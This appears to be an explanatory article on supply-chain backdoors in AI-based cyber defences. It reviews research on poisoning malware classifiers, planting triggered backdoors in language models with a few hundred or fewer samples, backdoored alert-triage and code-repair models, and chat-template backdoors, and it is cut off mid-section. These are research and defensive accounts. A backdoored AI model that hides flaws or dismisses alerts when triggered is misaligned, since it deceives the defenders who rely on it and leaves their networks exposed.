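# Backdoors planted in AI-based cyber defences through contractors and open-source projects

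## What is an AI-based cyber defence, and what would a backdoor in one do?

An AI-based cyber defence is a security product or service in which a trained model detects, judges, blocks or repairs something. Examples include a virus scanner trained to recognise malicious files and a language model that finds flaws in source code and proposes repairs. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that an attacker plants in a system to make it behave as they want under a condition they control. A defence with a backdoor does its job until that condition occurs, then fails in the way the attacker chose.

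Most organisations buy these defences or assemble them from models, data and code that outsiders provide, and many rely on the same suppliers. Tampering at one supplier could therefore expose many organisations at once. Wyatt Hoffman called this a systemic compromise in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), a policy paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

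### How a model learns

Most of these defences rely on a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

To train a malware classifier, developers collect many files and label each one malicious or harmless. They turn each file into numbers (its size, the system functions it calls, the sequences of bytes in it) and feed those to a neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1. A training algorithm compares the score with the label and adjusts each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the data, the scores mostly match the labels. The developers then pick a threshold, and the product blocks any file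 that scores above it. Hoffman explains that, ideally, the product also catches previously unseen variants of malware, because the network has learned general patterns and does not depend on a list of known files.

Those patterns exist only in the model's weights, which are stored as a very long table of numbers. An engineer can read a line of ordinary code to work out what it is for, but there is no comparable way to read a single weight. This is a large part of why a backdoor in a model is hard to look for.

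Training a model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers start with a pre-trained model, one that somebody has already trained on general data. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, so much of what it had already learned stays in place. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a current case, in which Google fine-tuned its general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash to find, check and patch security flaws. Given the same number of runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the fine-tuned model found 55 confirmed flaws and the original found 47, so on that test at least, most of the skill was there before fine-tuning.

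Later training can also sharply change one kind of behaviour. OpenAI built its GPT-5.6-Cyber model on the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, partly so that it would refuse fewer requests from vetted security researchers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the new model completed 95.0% of a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0%, even with the external safeguards off. OpenAI disclosed this change and its purpose. A backdoor would be a similar change, but its maker would hide it and make it take effect only under a certain condition.

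### Four kinds of defence and how each would fail

Malware classifiers, the oldest of the four, determine whether a file may run or whether an email attachment reaches its reader. A backdoored classifier would treat any malware carrying the attacker's mark as harmless, while still catching other malware. The mark might be a certain string of bytes or an unusual combination of file properties. Researchers have produced this effect in experiments by tampering with a small share of the training data.

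Network intrusion detection monitors traffic and user activity. The model learns what is normal on a network and flags departures from it, such as a computer that becomes active in the middle of the night or an employee who opens files unrelated to their work. There is far more data than people could read. Hoffman put the security company CrowdStrike's intake at around 250 billion events a day. A backdoored detector would score an intruder's activity as normal whenever it followed a pattern chosen by whoever planted the backdoor, such as a particular rhythm of connections. The detector would raise no alarm, so the defender could not tell from it that an intrusion was under way.

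What counts as normal keeps changing, so such a detector may have to keep learning after installation. A patient intruder could also use this learning to gradually accustom the system to their presence. The result resembles a backdoor, but the intruder has to create it separately on each network.

The newest kind uses language models to find and repair flaws in code. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes one such system, a scanner codenamed MDASH. It first indexes the code and maps where an outsider could reach it. Agents (language models with their own instructions and tools) then read the code and report suspected flaws with their evidence. A second group of agents argues for and against each report. The system then merges duplicates and, where the type of flaw allows, builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw. MDASH uses more than 100 agents running on several models,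 and it helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical.

A backdoored model could offer a patch that fixes one flaw and introduces another, or it could overlook flaws that carry a mark chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. The second failure seems harder to notice. In a pipeline like Microsoft's, the debating agents examine what the auditing agents have reported, so they would not debate a flaw that the auditing agents left out. Microsoft does run models of different origins against each other and treats their disagreement as information. How far that helps against a backdoor would depend on whether a second, untampered model reads the same code independently or only comments on the first model's findings.

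Human review has a similar gap. Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch that its scanning product, Claude Security, suggests, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). That person might spot a bad patch but would not see a flaw that the scan never reported. The best of these models are also better at finding flaws than most of the people who might check them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. If a model deliberately skipped a flaw like these, it is hard to see who would have caught the omission.

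As well as reporting threats, automatic response systems cut infected machines off from the network, install patches, reroute traffic or set up decoys. Hoffman expected the most capable ones to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in a simulated network and is rewarded for moves that help the defence. When he wrote, this was still largely academic work. His example of sabotage is a system that connects an infected machine to others, instead of isolating it, in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Commercial products differ in how much they do on their own. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a list of security firms that use its models, describes Abnormal as investigating and responding to anomalies "at machine speed", and Proofpoint and Zscaler as leaving the next step for a person to control or approve. When a person makes that decision, a backdoor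 produces bad advice, which takes effect only if the person follows it.

### Telling a backdoor from its near relatives

On ordinary inputs, a backdoored model gives nearly the same outputs as a clean version of the model. On any input that contains the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, it gives the output its planter wants. A buyer who measures accuracy on ordinary samples therefore learns almost nothing about whether a backdoor exists. Microsoft's scanner found all 21 flaws that the company had placed in a private test driver, with no false alarms. A backdoored scanner could have matched that score if none of the 21 flaws contained the trigger.

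Unlike a backdoor, a classifier's ordinary errors are not deliberate. Every classifier gets some files wrong, and it gets more wrong as conditions change from those in its training data. Attackers can exploit these errors if they have enough attempts. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser of CrowdStrike that an attacker with 500 tries has a more than 99% chance of getting past a detector that stops 99% of attacks. (If the tries are independent, the chance that all 500 fail is 0.99 to the power 500, about 0.7%.) For many criminals, a backdoor would therefore be a waste of effort. Its advantage is that it lets an attacker succeed on the first attempt, without hundreds of failures that might alert the defender.

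An attacker can also craft an input to fool a model that has no backdoor. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber took apart an antivirus product from the company Cylance and found that its model strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files. They attached those sequences to 384 malicious files, and the product let 84% of them through. Cylance disputed the researchers' description of this as a universal bypass and said that it had fixed the problem soon after hearing of it. The model had picked up this weakness in training without anyone intending it, and Skylight had to work to find it, whereas someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger from the start. But either kind of flaw can let malware through when the right characters are added, so a defender who discovers one may be unable to tell from the model's behaviour whether somebody put it there.

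A model backdoor sits in the model's weights, while a code backdoor sits in ordinary software, including the software that loads and runs a model, unpacks the files it scans or delivers its updates. An attacker who controls that software may not need to touch the model, since a few lines of code could report chosen files as "harmless" whatever their score. A code backdoor can also steal passwords or run commands, which a classifier's weights cannot do. But engineers can read code, delete the offending lines and send out a patch. With a flawed model, as Hoffman points out, the developer has to retrain, and closing one weakness may open others.

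Suppliers also build limits into their models openly, and in 2026 one such case reached the courts. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter its Claude model to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised, as reported in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, and a court in California had already found a parallel designation unlawful. Announced restrictions are not a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden. But the court's concern applies to backdoors too, since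 whoever trains a model can influence how it behaves after the customer has installed it.

### Who relies on these defences in late 2026

Machine learning was common in security products well before the current language models. Hoffman cites a 2019 survey in which 82% of respondents from American, British and German businesses said their company used a security product with some machine learning in it. He warns that vendors used the term freely in their marketing, so the figure is weak evidence of how much any of those products depended on a model.

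The newer dependence is easier to trace because the companies behind it announce their partners. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased Mythos Preview model for defensive work. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of the new organisations maintain code that others, including governments, rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

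Since August, Anthropic has been working with security companies to build Mythos models into the products they sell. The model runs in the background, and the customer receives only a list of patches or an alert. Anthropic designed it this way to keep a model that is good at attack out of the wrong hands. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents customers from examining the model their defence depends on. Vetted organisations can use the current version, Mythos 5.2, and Claude Security now runs on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards, so whatever the shared weights contain is present in both.

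OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its partner list has 16 security firms, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Zscaler, Darktrace and SentinelOne. The uses are often narrow, and some are still on trial. CrowdStrike uses the models to sort cloud risks, and Cisco says it is validating them. Consultancies and service companies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC use the models on behalf of clients, and access to the models stays with the partner, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Google is offering its fine-tuned cyber model to governments and trusted partners through CodeMender, its code-repair agent. Microsoft (2026) feeds findings from its MDASH scanner into Defender, its security suite, and in September it opened a preview of MDASH to selected US government customers, MeriTalk reported.

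A handful of companies train the models behind this long list of products. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are partners of both Anthropic and OpenAI. An organisation that buys from two security vendors for variety may be getting the same model twice. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) made the related point that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. The concentration is clearest for language models. Security vendors may train the older classifiers and intrusion detectors themselves, and partner lists don't cover those.

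US government agencies have also used Anthropic's models for cyber defence. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, reportedly received full access to Mythos Preview in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By July it was using Mythos to scan government code for flaws, according to three people familiar with the work (Reuters, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). In May the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws across government systems while planning to drop Anthropic's products, according to Business Today. After the September ruling, a spokesperson said the department had stopped using them (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). By then Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had called it a mistake that the department was "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD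 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said he was worried about falling behind if that one supplier did, and did not mention tampering. The remedy he described, using several models from several companies, is relevant to both risks.

An outage in June also showed how a problem with one supplier's model can affect many customers at once. The US government reportedly placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June, according to the dates in Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic told customers Mythos 5 was unavailable, and that even parts of the National Security Agency lost access. Customers could see this outage, but a backdoor in the same model would have reached them without their noticing. The outage isn't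 evidence that anyone has tampered with these products, but it shows how many defences one successful act of tampering could affect.

### Hoffman's scenario

Hoffman described that possibility five years before most of these products existed. He was writing about competition between states, and he expected attackers facing good machine-learning defences to target the places where those defences are made. He listed systemic compromise among the dangers and described it in three claims.

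First, an attacker could use contractors or open-source projects to put a backdoor into models that later end up in targets the attacker could not reach directly, leaving a wide range of civilian and government applications open to attack. Second, the malware an attacker writes to use the backdoor could accidentally spread beyond the intended system. Third, another malicious party could discover the backdoor and use it.

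Each of these three claims could be wrong independently of the others. A backdoor might reach thousands of systems while the malware written for it stays on one network, or whoever planted it might find a way to lock others out. Hoffman covered all three claims in a few sentences and did not put a probability on any of them. He presented the study as an exploration of "a possible worst-case scenario". It assumed that machine learning would eventually deliver sophisticated automated defences at scale, an assumption he called debatable. The deployments of 2026 have made that assumption much easier to accept, but the three claims remain untested.

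## How is a backdoor trained into a model that defends networks?

A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. An attacker gets examples of the behaviour they want into the training data, and the training algorithm fits the model's weights to those examples along with all the others. Researchers call this poisoning.

The planter has two aims. Write C for a model trained on clean data, B for the backdoored version, x for an ordinary input and x′ for the same input with the trigger added. The planter wants:

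B(x) = C(x) for every ordinary input

B(x′) = t for every input that carries the trigger

Here t is the output the planter has chosen, which for a malware classifier is always "harmless". *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), one of the first studies of backdoors in malware detection, describes the goal in nearly these terms.

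Both lines describe an ideal, which training approaches by minimising the sum of the model's error on ordinary inputs and its error on inputs with the trigger, where any answer other than t counts as an error. Someone who runs the training can specify this sum directly. Someone who can only contribute data can get much the same effect by slipping examples into the training set, because the developer's own algorithm adds up the error over everything in it. A model with many weights can usually keep both errors low, since a rare trigger interferes little with the rest of what the model learns.

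An accuracy test measures how well a model classifies ordinary files, so it reveals little about a backdoor that makes the model label files with a certain trigger harmless. Before any tampering, Severi and colleagues' classifier missed 1.67% of malware, or about 1,670 of the 100,000 malicious files in the test set. If a handful of those files happened to carry the trigger, the backdoor would add only a handful of errors to the 1,670. Harmless files that happened to carry it would add none, because "harmless" is the right answer for them. When the researchers poisoned the classifier, its accuracy on the ordinary test files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

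### Poisoning a malware classifier with harmless files

Severi and colleagues, of Northeastern University and the security company FireEye, started from how vendors get their training data. A commercial classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because there are so many custom programs, old versions and different compilers. Vendors therefore often rely on threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can submit a file. The platform runs each file through a pool of antivirus engines and uses their verdicts as the label. Vendors may add a smaller set of files they vetted themselves, but screening every incoming file takes specialists and a lot of time.

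An attacker can submit files to such a platform but cannot choose their labels. The engines would correctly label malware as malicious, so the attacker submits only harmless files. These are ordinary programs altered to share a certain combination of properties, and the engines correctly label them harmless. The vendor's model then trains on thousands of files with this combination, all labelled harmless, and learns to treat the combination as strong evidence that a file is harmless. Later the attacker gives a piece of malware the same combination, and this evidence outweighs the signs that the file is malicious. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. Every label in the training set is true, so a vendor who rechecks the labels will find nothing wrong.

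The attacker still has to decide which properties to use. Severi and colleagues chose them with SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. It estimates how far each feature of a file, such as its size or number of sections, pushed the score towards "malicious" or "harmless". This led to two strategies. One is to pick features and values that the model does not link strongly to either label. These are easy to take over, but the altered files look unlike anything else in the data. The other is to pick a combination already typical of harmless software. Those files blend in, but a lot of genuine data dilutes their influence on the model.

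The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each of 1.1 million Windows programs with 2,351 numerical features. The training set held 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. The researchers attacked a LightGBM model, which combines 100 decision trees, and a four-layer neural network. Poisoning 1% of the training set meant adding the trigger to 6,000 harmless files. The researchers tested the backdoor only on malware that a clean model caught without the trigger. With a trigger of eight features, the poisoned LightGBM model caught fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried it. Even 1,500 poisoned files, or 0.25% of the training set, were enough to make the model catch fewer than half of the marked files. The neural network needed a larger trigger. At 1% poisoning, it caught about 5% of the marked malware with a 32-feature trigger and less than 1% with a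 128-feature trigger.

These figures assume an attacker who can set any feature to any value that occurs in harmless files. In practice, most of EMBER's features are scrambled summaries that are hard to edit deliberately, and only 17 of the 2,351 can be changed without affecting others. When the researchers limited themselves to those 17 and again poisoned 6,000 files, LightGBM still caught between 56% and 83% of the marked malware, depending on the strategy, and the stealthiest strategy was the least effective. An even weaker attacker, who had a fifth of the training data and had to work out the trigger on a different model, lowered detection by about 11% with 6,000 files and about 40% with 24,000. Adding the trigger could also break the malware, and only 61–66% of the malicious programs that the researchers successfully altered still worked.

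So the attack that someone could carry out with real files looks much less decisive than the one behind the 3% figure. The marked malware still has a better than even chance of being caught, so an attacker cannot count on succeeding at the first attempt. Severi and colleagues point out that attackers who write their own software to suit the trigger might do better. It is also unclear how many poisoned files an attacker would need for a larger training set. The EMBER experiments varied the share of poisoned files within a training set of one size, so they do not show whether the attacker would need the same share or only the same number. If it is the same share, poisoning 1% of a commercial training set of 100 million files would take a million uploads.

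### Protecting only one author's malware

The EMBER backdoor was meant to let through any malware that carried the trigger. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own, and that a narrower backdoor may be harder to notice. They designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits that one malware author's programs already share. When a file carries the trigger, their objective is for the model to pass that author's malware as harmless, still classify other people's malware as malicious, and still classify harmless files as harmless.

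The test used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including malware from 400 families (groups of related programs, treated here as the work of one author). About 100 harmless apps, or 0.1% of the training set, were poisoned. For ten families of different sizes, the trigger then let 74% to 98% of the chosen family's samples pass as harmless. It also let through between 9% and 66% of the malware from other families, depending on the family chosen. It was least selective for families that closely resembled other malware, because they had few distinctive traits.

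This backdoor was harder to detect than the earlier, general one. A detection method that picked out most models with the earlier backdoor did barely better than guessing on this one. Yang and colleagues also had more success than the EMBER study with working software. They built the trigger from pieces of harmless apps' code, and for the three families they tried, 79–93% of samples passed as harmless. A backdoor like this suits an intruder who wants to bring one set of tools into a defended network. The trigger may also be less useful to other criminals who copy it, though the 66% figure suggests that this protection can be weak.

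### How few documents a language model needs

A language model, unlike a malware classifier, gets its general training from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than an attacker could practically write, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

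Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the phrase appears, then produce gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

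At every model size, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor and 250 succeeded, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded writing, and the backdoored models ended training with rises of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

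The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it directly on a freshly trained model, while many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning for a task. The results are good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, at least in models of up to 13 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards. But producing gibberish takes no judgement, whereas a backdoored code scanner would have to recognise a flaw, notice the trigger and leave that flaw out of an otherwise competent report. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier research had found harder to plant.

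A second set of experiments in the same study partly answers this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. They did the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service. The outcome again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. On the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The finding therefore extends to at least one behaviour that a developer would want to prevent, though complying with a request is still simpler to learn than selectively failing at a skilled job.

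One of the cheapest demonstrations also used fine-tuning. Katie Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-security company Semgrep. As Digital Trends reported in July 2026, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another even when told not to. That worked easily, so she tried a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably produced code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The whole experiment took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than small ones.

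Ten examples may not be enough for every purpose. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, tested a backdoor that made a model recommend a particular brand, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. With ten poisoned examples, their method worked 31–61% of the time, depending on the model, and with 200 it worked about 94–96% of the time. Success rates rose similarly for the other methods they tried. The tasks and models differ from Paxton-Fear's, and the *Digital Trends* report gives no success rate, so the two results don't conflict. In both cases, the number of examples needed was somewhere between ten and a few hundred, which one person could easily write.

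### Backdoors in models that do security work

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes the experiment that most closely resembles a working defence. In its imagined scenario, a small team guards critical infrastructure and receives thousands of alerts, about 90% of which need no action. The team uses a language model to decide which alerts to pass on to better tools. It then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model that scores higher on a security benchmark, but somebody has trained that version to dismiss every alert about one particular user.

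The researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious, and added 100 malicious alerts about one chosen user that they falsely labelled benign. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on these alerts. In a separate test, both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert about that user. On the general test, both scored 82.7%, compared with 18.0% and 17.3% for the original models, so a team that compared only those scores would choose the poisoned version.

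There are reasons to be cautious about those numbers, though. If the general test had the same mix of alerts as the 1,000, a model that called everything benign would have scored about 85%, better than either poisoned model. The original models scored around 18%, close to what a model would get by calling nearly everything malicious. The apparent improvement could therefore be largely a switch from raising too many alarms to raising too few. Even when fine-tuned on clean data, Llama wrongly dismissed 20% of the malicious alerts about the chosen user and Qwen dismissed 71%, so most of Qwen's blind spot existed without poisoning. The Llama result is better evidence, since poisoning raised its rate from 20% to 100%. But the alerts were all built to the same simple pattern, and Karlsen and Eilertsen say that real logs are far more varied.

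Experiments on models that write code are relevant to defences that repair it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration for the security company AISLE, Patrik Mada fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs. Each model was meant to insert malicious code only when working on a particular codebase, and otherwise gave its users no obvious reason for suspicion. Mada used a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers train instead of adjusting the whole model. This makes the tampering cheap, and Mada found it reliable regardless of a model's design or origin.

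A backdoor triggered by a strange phrase works only if somebody gets that phrase in front of the model. *Poison with Style*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, removes this requirement by using the formatting style of the surrounding code as the trigger. Developers routinely apply such styles, often through an automatic plugin in their editor, so they would activate the backdoor without doing anything unusual. The poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when the style was present, and their normal performance barely changed. This is the closest evidence that a model used to repair code could be backdoored to write bad patches. It is weaker evidence that a scanner could be backdoored to leave a flaw out of its report, since overlooking a flaw is a different behaviour from writing one.

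Evidence on network intrusion detectors is older and mostly concerns poisoning in general. Severi and colleagues' review of earlier work describes Kloft and Laskov's mathematical limits on how far an attacker can shift an anomaly detector that keeps learning from traffic. It also cites Rubinstein and colleagues, who used robust statistics to reduce the effect of small amounts of poisoned data on such detectors. Both studies address gradual poisoning rather than a backdoor with a trigger.

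### From the laboratory to a working product

In most of these experiments, the researchers poisoned a model, stopped training and tested it immediately. Vendors, however, retrain their classifiers regularly because malware changes, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison them but may also gradually remove a backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives probably depends largely on whether the poisoned files stay in the vendor's archive, because a model retrained on the same files would learn it again. Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded changes in malware over time by splitting their apps at random instead of by date, so the malware in the test came from the same period as the malware in training.

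There is a little direct evidence on whether backdoors in language models survive further training. Souly and colleagues planted a different harmless backdoor, a switch from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, then continued training it on clean text only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during general training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

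Adding trustworthy data to the training set protects less than one might hope. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on correctly labelled samples of about two thirds of the malware that the backdoor was meant to protect. The attack still worked at least 88% of the time on the three malware families they tried. Similarly, a hundredfold increase in clean examples hardly affected backdoor attacks on language models. Vendors who add clean data to counter a backdoor may therefore be spending money on the wrong defence.

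Several layers of detection help more, at least against malware. The classifiers in these studies classify a file without running it, and they are often only the first check. Other systems run the file in an isolated environment and record what it does. A trigger in the file's properties doesn't change the malware's behaviour, so a second layer of that kind could still detect the malware. But this works only if the file reaches the second layer. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, the model decides which alerts reach the better tools, so those tools never examine an alert it dismisses, and the same backdoor could do far more harm there.

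An attacker may not know which features the classifier uses. Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker does, and list this among the limitations of their work. Other gaps in the attacker's knowledge seem to matter less. When Yang and colleagues worked out the trigger on a model of a different size from the target, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. With only a tenth of the training data, success ranged from 49% to 95% depending on the malware family. Vendors don't usually publish their features, but the researchers who took apart Cylance's antivirus product in 2019 showed that determined outsiders can learn a good deal about how a commercial model reaches its verdicts.

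Fine-tuning attacks face a different obstacle, because somebody has to install the altered model. After Paxton-Fear's demonstration, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argued that people can hardly predict how an open-weight model will behave, even when they have all its weights. The security blog flyingpenguin objected in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, the short digital fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Anyone who has set their system to accept only the original release is therefore unaffected. This is correct, and it means that the ten-example demonstration was never a way into models that people had already installed. However, the team in Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario chose to switch models for a better score. The blog post also points out that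 customers who use a model through a provider's online service can't lock the version this way, because the provider can swap the weights at will.

Anthropic makes a similar point about its own result. It argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen material into the data that a particular developer uses, rather than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that a single web page would enter the training data could make that page longer.

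## How do contractors and open-source projects give an attacker a way in?

An attacker can get chosen material to a particular developer more easily if that developer already relies on them. Teams that build AI-based defences routinely use outside data, code and trained models, so an attacker who controls one of those sources doesn't have to break into the team's own systems. Hoffman argued that capable attackers would have more reason to use this route as machine-learning defences improved.

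### The attacker's choice

His argument starts from how hard it is to fool a model from outside. An attacker who knows a model's design, weights and training data can alter a piece of malware step by step until the malware's score falls below the threshold. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to guess. The attacker can train a substitute model, write malware that fools it and hope that the real model makes the same mistake, which depends on how alike the two models are. The attacker can also send the real model many test files and study how it classifies them.

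Both methods are practical against a commercially sold product, because the attacker can buy a copy. A defence that a state builds for its own networks is harder to study. Repeated probing may alert the defender, and some defences, such as a system that rearranges a network during an intrusion, are visible only from inside the network. The developers of a state-built defence may still start from someone else's pre-trained model or hire a contractor, which gives the attacker an indirect way in. Hoffman thought that a company adapting models for both commercial and military customers would be a tempting target.

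Hoffman concedes that attackers tend to take the easiest path. Many bypass the model by tricking an employee into revealing a password and then logging in. Others find a weakness that already exists, as Skylight Cyber's researchers did with Cylance's antivirus product. They used publicly accessible information and did not tamper with anything, which was much easier than sabotaging the model's training would have been.

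Whether an attacker does better to bypass a product or tamper with a supplier depends on the target, the consequences of failure and how good the defences are. A bypass like Skylight's suits a gang that attacks thousands of companies that use the same popular product. The gang can rehearse on its own copy and loses little if the vendor soon fixes the flaw. Tampering with a supplier suits an attacker who wants one well-guarded target and may get only one attempt, or who wants access to many organisations later. Hoffman notes that attackers have little need to sabotage machine-learning defences in advance if those defences remain easy to fool. Sabotage during development may be one of the few methods left if the defences become robust.

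A supplier is sometimes the easiest target. Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025) describes how attackers deceived one developer, Josh Junon, with an email that appeared to come from NPM, the main public library of JavaScript packages (pieces of code that other programmers reuse). Junon entered his login details and a one-time security code on a fake website whose address the attackers had apparently registered two days before sending the email. They then used his account to add malicious code to at least 18 packages, which together were downloaded more than two billion times a week.

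The malicious code only redirected cryptocurrency payments, and the attack ended quickly. But the attacker used a stolen password to carry out a supply-chain attack, so the objection about easy paths is weaker against Hoffman than it first appears. An attacker can take the easiest path into a supplier, and the supplier's normal deliveries then carry the malicious code to its customers.

### Where outside work enters a defence

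An attacker can tamper with an AI-based defence at several points between the first training file and the latest update.

| Point of access | What the attacker changes | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | The examples a developer trains on, or their labels | A model backdoor, or a flood of false alarms |
| Pre-trained models | The weights that other developers start from | A model backdoor that may survive in the models they build |
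| Outsourced training | The data, the training objective and the finished weights | A model backdoor made with full control over the training |
| Libraries | Code that the product loads | A code backdoor that steals passwords, runs commands or alters a model's verdicts |
| Build systems | The software that turns source code into a release | A code backdoor in an official release, with no trace in the source code |
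| Updates | New code or new weights for installed products | Either kind of backdoor, delivered to customers who already trust the product |
| Files shipped beside the weights | Settings and small programs that the model needs in order to run | Hidden instructions to a model whose weights are clean |

Attackers need the least access to tamper with data collection, because anyone can submit files to the shared platforms that vendors draw on, such as VirusTotal. In 2015, former employees of the Russian security company Kaspersky accused it of uploading fake malware samples to VirusTotal so that competitors' products would flag legitimate files. Kaspersky denied it. Hoffman uses the case to illustrate an attack on trust, in which customers lose confidence in a product because they see it block legitimate software.

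The allegation is weak evidence about backdoors because it remains unproven and describes an attempt to cause false alarms, whereas someone planting a backdoor usually wants the defence to raise no alarm. It does show how a shared pool of samples could affect several companies' products at once. The clean-label attack that Severi and colleagues designed would use the same kind of pool.

A contractor that trains the model has far more control than someone who uploads files. The contractor can choose how much weight to give the backdoor in training, and can test the result before delivery.

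Updates can give an attacker a way in because a defence has to keep changing. A vendor that retrains its malware classifier has to send the new weights to its customers. Someone who controls the update system could therefore replace a clean model with a backdoored one long after a customer has tested and approved the product. Attackers have long used updates to deliver ordinary malware. In 2017, for example, NotPetya reached its first victims through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program.

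### Instructions hidden beside the weights

The last row of the table is the least familiar. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers often downloads a compressed version that a volunteer has prepared. The most common format for these versions, GGUF, stores the weights and a chat template in a single file. The template is a small program that runs at every request and arranges the conversation into the format the model learned in training. Most users overlook it or think of it as formatting.

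Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned it into a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines. Write m for a conversation, T for the original template, T′ for the altered one and h for a hidden instruction. Then:

T′(m) = h + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

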